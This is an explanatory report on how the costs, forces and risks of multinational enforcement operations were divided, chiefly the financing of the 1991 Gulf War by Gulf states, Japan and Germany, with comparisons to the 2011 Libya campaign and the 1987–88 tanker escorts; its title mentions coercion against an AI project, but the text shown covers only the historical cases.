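# Who pays and who fights in multinational enforcement operations, from the 1991 Gulf War to Libya in 2011, and what this suggests for coercion against an AI project

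## What counts as paying for an enforcement operation?

An enforcement operation is military action by several states to make another state comply with a demand, with or without authority from the United Nations. Its burdens are paying for it, sending the ships, aircraft or troops, and accepting the danger. Burden-sharing is the usual name for how these burdens are divided among the states that take part or benefit, and allies have argued about it for decades. The Gulf War of 1991 and the air campaign over Libya in 2011 divided them very differently.

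In August 1990 Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the UN Security Council demanded that it withdraw. *Resolution 678* (1990), passed on 29 November by 12 votes to 2 with China abstaining, gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to comply. After that date, states co-operating with Kuwait's government could use "all necessary means" to make it do so. The Council also asked every state for "appropriate support", without saying what that meant or who should pay. The United States deployed about 540,000 troops and led the force that drove the Iraqi army out. In *Allied Contributions in Support of Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (1991), the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, counted 36 countries that sent forces or support units.

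In February 2011 Muammar Qadhafi's government in Libya used lethal force against protesters. On 17 March the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya, Authorizing ‘All Necessary Measures’* (2011) gives the text, which bans flights, permits states to protect civilians by force, and rules out foreign occupation of any kind. An American-led coalition began military action on 19 March, and NATO took sole command on 31 March, according to NATO (2012). By the end of October, aircraft from NATO members and partners had flown over 26,500 sorties. NATO's *Operation UNIFIED PROTECTOR Final Mission Stats* (2011) lists over 9,700 of them as strike sorties, meaning flights to attack or identify targets, whether or not the aircraft released a weapon.

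### Money, forces and danger

Money is what governments spend or give up, and forces are the people and equipment they send. Danger is harder to define, but it includes deaths among the people sent, retaliation against the homeland or bases on its territory, and the chance that voters will turn against a government whose soldiers die in another country's conflict.

A state can carry a lot of one burden and very little of another. In 1990 and 1991, Japan pledged billions of dollars towards American costs and offered transport by air and sea, but only for cargo other than weapons, ammunition or personnel, a senior GAO official told Congress (Conahan 1991, *Cost of Operation Desert Shield and Desert Storm and Allied Contributions*). Japan therefore contributed while staying far from the danger. Saudi Arabia paid too, but it also had the American army on its territory, within reach of Iraqi missiles.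 Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, known as the front-line states, lost heavily from the UN embargo on Iraq. Defence budgets don't record such losses, though the European Commission and 24 countries pledged aid to these and other affected states.

In 2011 Germany refused to send forces to Libya or share the danger of the operation. It abstained on Resolution 1973, and its ambassador, Peter Wittig, told the Council that he saw great risks, including large-scale loss of life and a long war that might spread through the region. Germany presumably still bore a small part of the cost, because by NATO's account every ally took part at least indirectly, through the alliance's command structures and common funding.

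Governments have no agreed way to compare different burdens, such as spending money and sending pilots over hostile air defences. A government that paid and a government that fought can therefore each sincerely believe it did more.

### Total cost, incremental cost and funding requirement

The cost of an operation also depends on what is counted. GAO's *Operation Desert Shield/Storm* (1991) uses three measures. Total cost covers raising, equipping and running the force, the extra costs of the operation, and related items such as forgiving a partner's debts. Incremental cost is what the operation costs beyond what the forces would have cost in peacetime. It excludes a regular soldier's ordinary pay, which the army would have paid anyway, but includes danger pay and the wages of called-up reservists. The funding requirement is the part of the incremental cost for which the government must find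 new money. A lost tank that the army decides not to replace, or donated fuel that it burns, adds to the incremental cost but not to the funding requirement.

In a hypothetical operation, the leading state sends a naval squadron to keep a strait open for a year. Ordinary pay and upkeep come to $550 million, which it would have spent even with the ships in port. The operation adds $50 million in danger pay and reservists' wages, $150 million in fuel, $120 million in ammunition and repairs, and the loss of an old ship worth $80 million, which the navy does not plan to replace. A friendly government supplies $100 million of the fuel free. The leading state also writes off $50 million that a neighbour owes it, in return for the use of a port. Other partners send $220 million in cash.

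| Measure | How it adds up | Amount | Share the partners covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 550 + 50 + 150 + 120 + 80 + 50 | $1,000 million | 32% (cash and fuel) |
| Incremental cost | 50 + 150 + 120 + 80 | $400 million | 80% (cash and fuel) |
| Funding requirement | 400 less the free fuel (100) and the unreplaced ship (80) | $220 million | 100% (cash) |

Depending on the row, the partners paid for a third of the operation, most of it, or all of it. A minister in the leading state who wants more money will quote the top row and the partners' ministers will quote the bottom one, both truthfully. Real estimates can vary just as widely. In September 1991, American estimates of the Gulf War's cost were over $100 billion, $61.1 billion and $47.5 billion.

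Incremental cost looks like the fairest of these, but calculating it requires estimating what the same forces would have spent in a peaceful year. GAO found that American units in 1990 and 1991 recorded only their total spending, and staff at higher headquarters subtracted the normal part afterwards. One command reported $1.5 billion of expenses for three months and put about $1 billion of it under "Special Activities", which its budget officials could not break down. There was also disagreement about what to include. The official estimate counted some $1.6 billion for the higher fuel prices that the Pentagon was paying on unrelated activities worldwide, which Conahan did not think was a cost of the operation. One could argue that it was, because the crisis had pushed up the oil price, but by that reasoning everyone who paid more for fuel was also contributing to the operation.

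Total cost is even less clearly defined, because it depends on how much of the cost of a standing army is counted toward a single operation. In January 1991, GAO's *Cost and Financing of Operation Desert Shield* put the baseline cost at $100 billion for a full year's deployment. By September, GAO was using a figure of about $50 billion.

### Which way the money moves

Money can flow towards the state that leads an operation, away from it, or not at all.

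In 1990 and 1991, money flowed to the coalition's leader, the United States. Congress created the Defense Cooperation Account, a US Treasury account that could receive cash from foreign governments. The Pentagon could not spend any of this money until Congress authorised its transfer. Donors also had some say in how it was used. Japan and Germany specified that the cash they gave towards their 1990 pledges should pay for moving American troops, equipment and materials to the Gulf. An arrangement like this suits rich states that cannot or will not fight, provided another state can and will do most of the fighting.

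NATO's usual rule is that costs lie where they fall, meaning that each state pays for the forces it sends. NATO gives the example of a fighter jet, whose cost lies with the nation that makes it available. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *NATO's direct funding arrangements* (2024) explains that no member has to contribute to an operation, even when all the members have agreed to mount it. A willing state therefore takes on both the expense and the danger, while a reluctant one pays next to nothing. In Libya, the members shared the cost of the alliance's own radar aircraft, estimated at €5.4 million a month, and extra headquarters costs of about €800,000 a month, and the states that flew paid the rest. The shared costs came to roughly €43 million over seven months, which is very little for a campaign of 26,500 sorties.

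The leader may also pay its partners to take part. Marina Henke (2019) calls the states that care most about an operation "pivotal states" and finds that they provided most of the money for such payments in cases from the Korean War to Iraq and Somalia. She separates deployment subsidies, which help cover the direct costs of taking part, from political side deals unrelated to those costs, such as trade agreements, debt relief or the lifting of sanctions. The recipients tend to be states too poor to deploy unaided, states whose presence the leader thinks critical, and opportunists. Henke admits that the evidence is patchy, because payers want the coalition to look spontaneous and recipients don't want to look bought.

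One operation can combine these arrangements. In the Gulf War, the United States collected cash from some partners and forgave Egypt a $7 billion debt.

Contributors can also provide fuel, food, water, transport, equipment or facilities instead of cash. This in-kind support can be worth as much to an army as money, and sometimes more, since fuel supplied at the port doesn't have to be shipped in. However, its value is partly guesswork. Saudi Arabia took over the contracts for feeding American troops in November 1990, and American officials kept valuing the food at what the United States had paid before. Conahan told Congress that the amount the Saudis actually paid was unknown.

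### Free riding

A smaller operation in the Persian Gulf preceded the 1991 war. In late 1986, during the Iran-Iraq War, Iran began attacking ships in the Gulf. The United States put Kuwaiti tankers under its own flag and escorted them, and Belgium, Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands sent warships to escort their own merchant ships and clear mines. This informal effort was more protection than enforcement, but it raised the same questions about who was paying as the 1991 war. GAO's *Burden Sharing* (1990) tries to answer them.

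American sailors guarding Gulf oil were also protecting their own country's supply, even though the United States drew only 7 percent of its daily oil consumption from the Gulf, compared with 74 percent for the Netherlands and 58 percent for Japan. Oil has a world price, and a country that loses its Gulf supply will bid for oil from elsewhere. GAO used a Department of Energy simulator to estimate what would have happened if all Gulf oil had stopped in early 1987. The United States would have lost 1.28 million barrels a day at first, and 2.30 million once other importers started competing for the remaining oil. Japan's shortfall would have shrunk from 1.93 million to 0.76 million. In a separate run that closed only the Strait of Hormuz, the price of imported crude rose from about $18 to $43 a barrel. GAO did not check the simulator independently, so the exact figures deserve some caution,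 though it is ordinary economics that importers would compete for scarce oil.

Open sea lanes benefited every country that imported oil, and nobody could withhold that benefit from countries that had sent nothing. This makes free riding possible. A state free rides when it enjoys the result of a common effort but contributes less than it would if the result depended on its contribution. Accusations of free riding arose at once in the 1990 crisis. The Los Angeles Times' *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions* described Japan and Germany as two of the biggest beneficiaries of the American build-up and accused both of shirking. It quoted a senior German official's view that, as the deployment was mainly American, "it should be paid for by one nation."

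The charge is easy to make and hard to prove. It rests on a guess about what the accused state would have given if nobody else had been going to act, and no one gets to observe that. Nor does a small contribution prove it, since a state may give little because it has little, or because it thinks the operation a mistake. (Formal theories of contribution try to tell these motives apart.)

### The search for a common measure

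GAO first asked the six governments what the Gulf escorts had cost them. Only three gave an estimate of incremental cost, ranging from $100 million to $240 million. The estimates were not directly comparable. Britain, France and the United States already kept ships in the region, while Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands had to send theirs. The United States excluded its sailors' pay except for danger pay, and other countries may have counted differently. Italy's figure was nearly half of France's, which seemed disproportionate to GAO because the French force included an aircraft carrier.

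The American figure of about $240 million is net of roughly $155 million in free fuel from the Gulf states, without which it would have been near $395 million. In the last few months of the accounts, the fuel credit is larger than the spending, so the net cost is negative. The same accounts include about $57 million for repairs to the USS Samuel B. Roberts, a frigate that hit an Iranian mine in April 1988. This repair bill is one of the few figures that reflect danger at all.

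Because the governments' figures could not be compared, GAO estimated each country's share of the effort from the ships it sent. It multiplied the days each ship spent in the Gulf from October 1987 to August 1988 by the American daily operating cost for that type of ship, which ranged from $1,500 for a minesweeper to $74,000 for an aircraft carrier. GAO left out support ships, amphibious ships, crews' pay and the voyage to the Gulf. By this measure, the United States contributed about 40 percent of the effort, France 34 percent, Britain 10 percent, Belgium and the Netherlands together 9 percent, and Italy 7 percent.

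By Italy's own estimate of cost, it had spent about two-fifths as much as the United States, but by GAO's method it had spent less than a fifth as much. GAO acknowledges that Britain came out low because it had not assigned a carrier. The stated shares are also hard to derive from the stated rates. At $1,500 a day, the four Belgian and Dutch minesweepers come to less than $2 million for their whole deployment, while the French carrier alone comes to nearly $25 million. Those figures do not seem to fit a ratio of 9 to 34, even without counting the other French ships.

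A worse problem, which better arithmetic would not fix, is that this method does not account for danger. It values a day of minesweeping at about a fiftieth of a day aboard a carrier, even though minesweepers have to go where the mines are.

The countries that sent no ships to the Gulf do not fit the scale. West Germany read its constitution as forbidding a naval presence there, so it sent ships to the Mediterranean, where they were safe, and this released American ships for the Gulf. Luxembourg, which has no navy, gave $400,000 towards the upkeep of other countries' forces. Japan spent $9 million on a navigation system and claimed credit for $500 million in loans, $200 million of it to Jordan, which is not on the Gulf. The loans were cheap, but they had to be repaid, in Oman's case over 23 years at 4.4 percent interest, so they cost Japan much less than the sum it claimed.

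The Congressional Research Service (2012) notes that deployment costs are still hard to compare because states calculate them differently. The Pentagon put American military spending on the war in Afghanistan at $825 billion up to the end of 2020, while a Brown University study that included interest on war debt and veterans' care estimated about $2.3 trillion. Estimates of Britain's spending there range from £22.2 billion to over £40 billion, according to SIPRI.

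## Who paid for Desert Storm, and what was left for the United States?

The Gulf War's finances are unusually well documented because Congress ordered yearly audits of foreign contributions to the Pentagon. In July 1991, five months after the fighting ended, GAO told Congress that foreign governments had pledged just under $54 billion towards American costs. The table shows each donor's pledges for the build-up in late 1990 and for the first three months of 1991, in millions of dollars. The last column, from GAO's *Operations Desert Shield/Storm* (1992), shows the cash and goods received by April 1992.

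| Donor | Pledged for Aug–Dec 1990 | Pledged for Jan–Mar 1991 | Total pledge | Share of pledges | Delivered by April 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 3,339 | 13,500 | 16,839 | 31.2% | 16,839 |
| Kuwait | 2,506 | 13,500 | 16,006 | 29.7% | 16,058 |
| Japan | 1,740 | 8,332 | 10,072 | 18.7% | 10,012 |
| Germany | 1,072 | 5,500 | 6,572 | 12.2% | 6,455 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1,000 | 3,087 | 4,087 | 7.6% | 4,088 |
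| South Korea | 80 | 275 | 355 | 0.7% | 251 |
| Others | 3 | 18 | 21 | under 0.1% | 29 |
| Total | 9,740 | 44,212 | 53,952 | 100% | 53,732 |

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates pledged 68 percent of the total, and Japan and Germany pledged another 31 percent. Almost all of it arrived. Kuwait delivered slightly more than the pledge shown in the table because it provided transport and supplies on top of its cash.

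### Two rounds of pledges

In August and September 1990, senior officials from the State, Defense and Treasury departments asked other governments to help pay for the American deployment. President George H. W. Bush sent Secretary of State James Baker and Treasury Secretary Nicholas Brady abroad to collect pledges. Within weeks they had commitments of $20 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aid OKd for Nations Hurt by Embargo*. Half was for American forces and half for Egypt, Turkey and Jordan.

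Kuwait seems to have followed that split exactly. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Friday, September 7, 1990*, an entry in a daily chronology, records that the emir met Baker and then announced $5 billion for the military and economic campaign against Iraq. The United States counted $2.5 billion from Kuwait for 1990, and Kuwait pledged the same amount in aid to the three front-line states.

Saudi Arabia put no figure on its first pledge. The $3.3 billion in the table is the Pentagon's later total of the goods the Saudis had supplied by December and the expenses they had agreed to reimburse.

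The second appeal, in early 1991, raised far more. When war broke out in January, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia pledged another $13.5 billion to cover allied military costs through March, according to *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991), from the American publisher MERIP (Middle East Research and Information Project). Kuwait pledged the same amount. Pledges from all donors came to about $1.9 billion a month for the last five months of 1990 and $14.7 billion a month for the first three of 1991.

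Most of the money for 1991 came in fixed sums that governments had pledged before anyone knew how long the war would last. The Pentagon was ordering supplies for 90 days of fighting, but the war took about six weeks. This lowered the cost of the war, while the pledges stayed the same.

### Why the Gulf states agreed

Bush ordered American troops to the region five days after the invasion, before Baker and Brady had set off on their tours. The Gulf states could in theory have left the United States to pay for protecting them, but they had good reasons not to try.

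Kuwait had the plainest reason to pay, because Iraq had occupied the whole country and the government in exile had no army capable of recovering it. Saudi Arabia still held its territory, but it depended on foreign troops to stop the Iraqi forces on its border from crossing. Refusing to pay would probably have infuriated Congress, which was already complaining about rich allies, and the Saudis needed American forces to stay until the danger had passed. For each government, about $16 billion was a large sum but a reasonable price for recovering or protecting its territory.

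Saudi Arabia also had extra income because the crisis had pushed up the price of oil. *Keeping an Eye on the Allies*, published during the war by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, estimated that $14 billion of Saudi pledges equaled about one year's profit from the increase. At that rate, the final Saudi pledge to the United States would have taken about 14 months of extra profit. But the oil price had peaked in November 1990 and then dropped, so the windfall was presumably smaller than this comparison suggests. Kuwait had no windfall because Iraq held its oilfields, so it must have paid from savings or borrowing.

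Saudi Arabia was slow to pay despite its extra income. By mid-May 1991 it had delivered 47 percent of its pledge and Kuwait 58 percent, by Conahan's figures. Japan had delivered 88 percent by then, the Emirates 94 percent and Germany nearly everything. In July, Saudi Arabia still owed $4.1 billion in cash and had not said when it would pay. But it also had many other bills. Of the roughly $7 billion that the Heritage Foundation counted as Saudi spending by early 1991, only $760 million had gone directly to the US Treasury, and the rest to Arab states in the coalition. MERIP adds that the kingdom was also slow to give other states cash, although it was already supplying fuel worth $180 million a month.

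### The Defense Cooperation Account

The law that created the Defense Cooperation Account on 1 October 1990 allowed the secretary of defense to accept money, property and services from any person, government or international organisation. About 700 private citizens sent a total of $517,000.

Most governments wired dollars directly into the account. Of 60 government deposits in the first year, 11 came in other currencies, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York converted. The Pentagon had the Treasury invest the money in short-term American securities, usually within a day or two. By April 1992 the account had earned $685 million in interest.

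Only Congress could release the money, and the administration wanted a working capital fund that would give the Pentagon more direct access. GAO's *The Administration's Proposal for Financing Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (February 1991) advised against this, citing doubts about the cost estimates, and recommended that Congress release money in periodic instalments. Congress released $44.5 billion through four laws passed between November 1990 and June 1991, but $42.6 billion of it came in a single law in April. That month Congress also set aside $15 billion of taxpayers' money in a separate reserve, the Persian Gulf Regional Defense Fund, in case the foreign money ran short.

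The foreign cash arrived too late for the first stage of the deployment. In August and September 1990 the Pentagon took money from less urgent programmes and invoked the Feed and Forage Act, a Civil War law that lets the armed forces exceed their budgets for necessities such as food, fuel and transport. Congress then covered $2.1 billion of these early costs from the Treasury. Donors never repaid that sum, which later mattered in the argument over whether the United States had profited.

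The rules also gave military units a reason to describe ordinary purchases as war costs. Congress had capped defence spending in 1990 but exempted the operation's incremental costs. Johnson (1991) explains that this is why the official estimates concentrated on the extra burden on the Pentagon's budget. Officials at Army installations told GAO that early on they had turned down as many as 40 percent of requests, including those for cellular phones, photographic film and air conditioners.

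GAO could trace the foreign money from the account to the correct Pentagon budgets, but it could not confirm that the money was then spent on the extra costs of the war, because the Pentagon's accounting systems could not reliably separate those costs.

### Goods instead of cash

By September 1991, the Pentagon had received goods and services that it valued at $5.6 billion, including $3.9 billion from Saudi Arabia. GAO reported that the Pentagon relied entirely on its own estimates for about 70 percent of the total, for which it had no figures from the donors.

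Saudi fuel illustrates the difficulty. American officials valued it at $1.08 a gallon, the average price the Pentagon had paid for jet fuel in September 1990, and used that price for diesel and motor fuel too. Saudi Arabia pumps its own oil, so producing the fuel must have cost it much less, but it could have sold the fuel abroad at crisis prices. The officials had no bills for electricity and water, so they used their own judgement about the rates.

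Other donors' goods were easier to price. Japan could show its contracts with suppliers. American firms provided almost three quarters of its equipment and services by value. Germany sent trucks and other equipment from the former East German army. Nobody knew what this equipment had cost to make, so German officials estimated its value and adjusted for age and condition. Some of the heavy trucks arrived in poor shape, and American units struggled to run and maintain them.

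This guesswork has little effect on the total. If the Saudi goods were worth only half of the American estimate, allied contributions would fall by about $2 billion, or less than 4 percent.

A bigger problem with goods was that they could stop being needed. South Korea ran into this after a disagreement about who its money was for had already reduced its pledge.

In January 1991 Korea announced $280 million "for the multinational force in the Gulf, the U.S. in particular." Another $25 million held back from its earlier pledge brought the 1991 total to $305 million. In February the Korean defence minister wrote to his American counterpart, Dick Cheney, that the 1991 pledge was only for the United States. In June the vice foreign minister wrote to the American embassy that it was for the whole force. As far as GAO knew, nobody had signed a formal agreement, and in July the United States accepted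 that the pledge was for the whole force. Korea gave $30 million to Britain, and its pledge to the United States for both years fell from $385 million to $355 million. American officials attributed this to a misunderstanding between governments, and they explained a much larger cut in Japan's pledge the same way.

Korea had promised $175 million of its 1991 contribution as transport and equipment, but most of this was still outstanding when the war ended. It offered aircraft and ships to take American cargo home, along with chemical protective clothing, vehicles and gas masks. The Pentagon needed no more aircraft, and it would take the equipment only to replace stocks that American forces in Korea had used up for the war. By April 1992, Korea had paid all the cash it promised but still owed $104 million in goods and services that the Pentagon did not need.

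Germany also offered ammunition, worth over $200 million, which the Pentagon declined because the war was over. The Pentagon treated Germany's pledge as fulfilled, even though deliveries were $117 million short. Korea got no such credit for its offers, and the accounts show it meeting only 71 percent of its pledge. The two cases seem much alike, except perhaps that the German ammunition was ready to ship.

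### How much was left for the United States

Allies pledged $54 billion, which was a different share of the cost under each of the three measures. The figures below are in billions of dollars and use American estimates from 1991.

| Measure | Estimated cost | Allied pledges | Left for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 61.1 | 54.0 (cash and goods) | 7.1, or 12% |
| Total cost, at GAO's minimum | 100 | 54.0 (cash and goods) | 46, or 46% |
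| Total cost, adding up its parts | 121 | 54.0 (cash and goods) | 67, or 55% |
| Funding requirement, fiscal years 1991 and 1992 | 47.5 | 48.3 (cash only) | nothing, with 0.8 over |

Total cost has two rows because GAO described it vaguely. In 1991, GAO said the total exceeded $100 billion, but the parts it listed add up to about $121 billion at most: about $50 billion for the standing force, up to $10 billion for related costs such as debt relief for Egypt, and $61 billion of incremental cost. In May 1992, GAO changed its wording to "over $120 billion", though none of the parts had grown. Officials told Congress in 1991 that the allies had pledged about half of the total cost, but by GAO's own figures the share was nearer 45 percent.

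Only cash counts towards the funding requirement, because GAO had already excluded the free goods from it. Adding the goods to allied contributions would count them twice and show a false surplus of over $6 billion.

Incremental cost is the closest of these measures to what the war itself cost the United States. The United States supplied most of the troops but paid about an eighth of that cost.

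### Did Washington make a profit?

In September 1990, four months before the war began, the New York Times wrote that the foreign money "may even produce a profit for the Treasury", according to the Institute for Palestine Studies.

The official figures of 1991 seemed to support this. Expected cash exceeded the funding requirement by $800 million, and GAO told Congress in July that taxpayers' money would not be needed. In May 1992, GAO reported that the account would not fully cover the operation's incremental costs or its funding requirement, but also that it should have almost $2.3 billion left over.

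These statements look contradictory, but the estimate of incremental cost was $61.1 billion in both years. GAO had changed which funding needs it was counting. In 1991 it compared the cash with what the Pentagon and a few other agencies needed for fiscal years 1991 and 1992. In 1992 it added costs from before and after that period:

| Funding need | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Pentagon needs for fiscal years 1991 and 1992 | 47.1 |
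| Costs for fiscal year 1990 that Congress paid from the Treasury | 2.1 |
| Money that the Pentagon moved from other programmes | 1.0 |
| Future benefits for veterans and their families, at present value | 3.9 |
| Total | 54.1 |

The account had taken in $48.75 billion, including interest, which was more than $5 billion short of that total. It still had money left because Congress had released only $46.5 billion. None of the money had yet gone to the veterans' benefits or to repaying the Treasury for the costs of 1990.

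GAO had already listed all of the added items in September 1991. Even in its July testimony, it had noted that including the $2.1 billion from 1990 would bring the requirement to $49.6 billion, more than the $48.4 billion in cash it then expected. The assurance about taxpayers' money was therefore true only of the bills for 1991 and 1992.

A fuller calculation subtracts $5.8 billion of free goods and the $48.75 billion in the account from the incremental cost of $61.1 billion. This leaves the United States about $6.5 billion out of pocket. Washington would have made a profit only if the official cost estimate were too high by more than a tenth.

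That is more plausible than it sounds, because GAO thought the estimate was too high in several places. The Military Airlift Command, which flew troops and equipment to the Gulf, charged other parts of the armed forces its regular rates even when it was using free fuel. It also kept charging for fixed costs after recovering them for the year. In the Marine Corps, the largest category of "expended" munitions was opened crates of unfired ammunition, some of which officials expected to reuse.

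By 1992 the overcharging and overbuying had produced surpluses of at least $2.6 billion in the Pentagon's internal funds. Congress used $600 million of this to reduce the ordinary defence budget for 1992, and the Pentagon cut its 1993 request by more than $2 billion because of the surpluses. This is the best evidence for the charge of profiteering, because foreign governments had paid for war supplies, and the unused ones then saved American taxpayers money on ordinary defence.

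Someone who wanted to show a profit could exclude from the $6.5 billion the future veterans' benefits ($3.9 billion) and the lost equipment and spent munitions that the Pentagon did not plan to replace ($1.2 billion). Subtracting the surpluses as well would produce a profit of a little over $1 billion.

That result is fragile. In 1992, the Army doubled its estimate of the repairs that its equipment needed, from $1.7 billion to almost $3.5 billion, because early inspections had missed some of the problems. If the new figure was right, the extra repairs would more than cancel the profit. (GAO was wary of it, since war damage and ordinary wear are hard to tell apart months later.)

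Leaving out the veterans' benefits is also hard to justify, because the government had promised the money. Most of the $3.9 billion arguably did not belong in the official estimate, since by law only costs up to fiscal year 1995 counted as incremental costs of the war. The benefits included $2.5 billion in pensions, payable to veterans or their survivors over as long as a century. Apart from danger pay, they are the main item in the accounts that reflects the danger to American troops.

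The United States therefore did not profit from the war, but it came close enough to breaking even that the charge was reasonable to investigate. GAO wanted Congress to use the leftover cash to repay the Treasury for money already spent, while the Pentagon wanted it for maintenance. In September 1992 Congress gave the Pentagon access to the leftover cash and abolished the $15 billion reserve, from which only $320.5 million had been drawn, for humanitarian relief. GAO recorded its recommendation on the leftover cash as implemented, although Congress appears to have done the opposite.

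### Paying to hold the embargo together

The $54 billion covers only contributions to the United States. By May 1991, donors had also pledged $16.1 billion to countries hurt by the embargo on Iraq and had paid $8.9 billion of it.

The embargo depended on Iraq's neighbours, which had to give up trade and income to enforce it. Turkey, for instance, agreed within days of the invasion to shut the pipelines carrying Iraqi oil across its territory. Without help, these governments would have had a growing incentive to let goods through. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 1990 that the Bush administration feared the embargo would fail unless significant aid reached the states bearing its cost.

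The administration set up the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group to assess these countries' needs and find donors. Hansard's *HL Deb 17 January 1991 vol 524 c83WA* (1991), from the British parliamentary record, says the United States created the group and the US Treasury staffed and chaired it. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank attended as advisers. In Hansard's *HL Deb 14 February 1991 vol 526 cc12-3WA* (1991), Lord Kennet asked whether the United Nations should take over the group, since the Treasury's first duty was to the United States. The government replied that this would serve no useful purpose.

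Conahan gave Congress a breakdown of the aid in May 1991, in millions of dollars:

| Donor | Pledged | Paid by May 1991 | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates | 9,804 | 6,708 | 68% |
| European Community and its members | 3,216 | 1,226 | 38% |
| Japan | 2,607 | 803 | 31% |
| Others | 512 | 174 | 34% |
| Total | 16,139 | 8,911 | 55% |

The three Gulf states were again the largest donors. Counting the aid together with the contributions to the United States, they pledged almost $47 billion out of $70 billion, or two thirds.

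Egypt, Turkey and Jordan were to receive $11.7 billion of the aid. The Gulf states pledged more than four fifths of the other $4.4 billion, which was for a wider group of countries that included Syria, Morocco and Pakistan. Some of these countries sent troops to the coalition, so not all of this money can have been simply compensation for lost trade.

The headline figures somewhat overstate the donors' generosity because they add loans to gifts. Only about a fifth of Germany's package for Egypt, for example, was a gift. MERIP's *Economic Impact of the Crisis in Egypt* (1991) lists a grant of $135 million for imports, a cheap loan of $159 million, and $365 million in older project loans that Germany had been withholding because Egypt was behind on its debts.

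The aid also arrived more slowly than the money for the United States. GAO's *Persian Gulf* (1991) found that donors had paid $10.6 billion, or 65 percent, of the aid by October 1991, while the United States had received 94 percent of its pledges by mid-November. This was partly because aid projects take time to set up. But the United States was also in a better position than Jordan to insist on payment, especially from donors that relied on it for their defence.

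## Why did Japan and Germany pay rather than fight, and what did it gain them?

Japan and Germany were the largest donors outside the Gulf. Both relied on American forces for their defence, and both governments read their postwar constitutions as ruling out combat against Iraq.

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes. Before 1990, Japan had never sent its armed forces, the Self-Defense Forces, even on a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, lets the government use the armed forces only for defence or where the text expressly allows it. German governments took defence to mean defending Germany and its NATO allies, which left out Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

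### Japan's first $4 billion

Japan imposed sanctions on Iraq on 5 August 1990, a day before the UN Security Council did. Nakanishi (2011), in *The Gulf War and Japanese Diplomacy*, thinks officials were thinking of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The Western powers had responded to that invasion by supporting local fighters without joining the war, and a similar response in 1990 would have required little of Japan. According to Tadokoro, in *Japanese Diplomacy and the First Gulf War*, Yukio Okamoto, a diplomat who handled relations with the United States, at first thought the crisis was a matter for the Foreign Ministry's Middle East bureau. He changed his mind when Bush asked for minesweepers and supply ships.

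Bush telephoned Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, on 14 August. In *Foreign Policy Decision Making in Japan During the Gulf War*, Nelidov (2023) writes that Bush wanted help clearing mines and delivering humanitarian aid. A former head of the Foreign Ministry's North American bureau remembered a request to clear mines and transport weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US asked Japan to send SDF during Gulf War* (2021). The difference mattered because the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, the government's legal office, held that the Self-Defense Forces could not carry supplies for the coalition, since transporting arms was part of using force.

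Kaifu spoke of legal and political difficulties and looked for civilians to send instead. On 29 August his government offered ships, aircraft and a medical team of about 100 people. The Los Angeles Times reported that private firms and labour unions were reluctant to enter an area closed to Japan's own armed forces, and that only about two dozen people volunteered for the medical team. The trade ministry objected even to sending trucks, which it classed as arms exports. When a Japanese diplomat explained that Japan could do almost nothing about transport, the Americans pointed out that many of the ships then in the Gulf were bound for Japan.

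That left Japan with money to offer. Nakanishi says that the government first proposed $10 million, then raised it to $1 billion the next day after a cold American response. Officials had been discussing $1 billion all along, so the smaller figure gained Japan nothing and made the larger one look like the result of pressure. When Kaifu telephoned Bush with the offer, Bush said "Thank you," sounding disappointed, and hung up. The Japan Times' *Security alliance redefined after end of Cold War* (2001) quotes Nobuo Ishihara, an official who was listening in, as saying, "We had thought we were offering a pretty good amount." But Ishihara also recalled that the Foreign Ministry had recommended $2 billion to $3 billion and that the Finance Ministry had talked Kaifu down, so at least some officials must have known that the offer was low.

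In a poll by the Kyodo news agency, 59 percent of Japanese voters were satisfied with the country's contribution, 22 percent thought it excessive and 16 percent thought it too small. Eighty-three percent opposed sending the Self-Defense Forces to the Gulf.

On 7 September Treasury Secretary Brady came to Tokyo and asked for another $1 billion for the coalition and $2 billion for the front-line states. The Finance Ministry resisted for a week, then agreed to both. This brought Japan's pledge to $4 billion, half for the multinational forces and half for long-term, low-interest loans to Egypt, Turkey and Jordan. The coalition could use its half only for "non-lethal" equipment, and Japanese diplomats emphasised that most of it would be bought in the United States. According to the GAO, Japan reserved about $960 million for transport, more than half of the $1.74 billion the United States received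 from this first round.

### The bill to send people

Washington still wanted Japanese personnel. When Bush and Kaifu met in New York on 29 September, Bush said the world would appreciate the involvement of Japanese "forces", according to a cable that Japan declassified in 2021. Kaifu replied that it was the first such request since the Second World War and that Japan needed time to discuss it.

He was already working on a United Nations Peace Cooperation Bill, which would create a corps that could include members of the Self-Defense Forces but would not threaten or use force. On 12 October he told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that the crisis was the most severe trial the country had faced since 1945 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 1991). He argued that Japan had prospered in a peaceful world and that its position obliged it to help keep the peace.

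Kaifu had first wanted a civilian corps similar to Japan's overseas volunteers. Under the next plan, soldiers would leave the armed forces for the length of the mission and travel as staff of the Prime Minister's Office. The Defense Agency objected that soldiers trained to act as a unit and would be ineffective as individuals. In the final draft, the soldiers held both jobs at once and could carry light arms for self-defence.

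The Foreign Ministry had less than a month to write all this, and the haste was evident in the debates, where ministers contradicted one another and could not explain what weapons the corps would have or whether its members could shoot back if attacked. Under questioning, Kaifu and the head of the Legislation Bureau essentially confirmed that the Self-Defense Forces could not take part in the coalition if its actions were connected to the use of force. This was a serious concession because the coalition was preparing for war.

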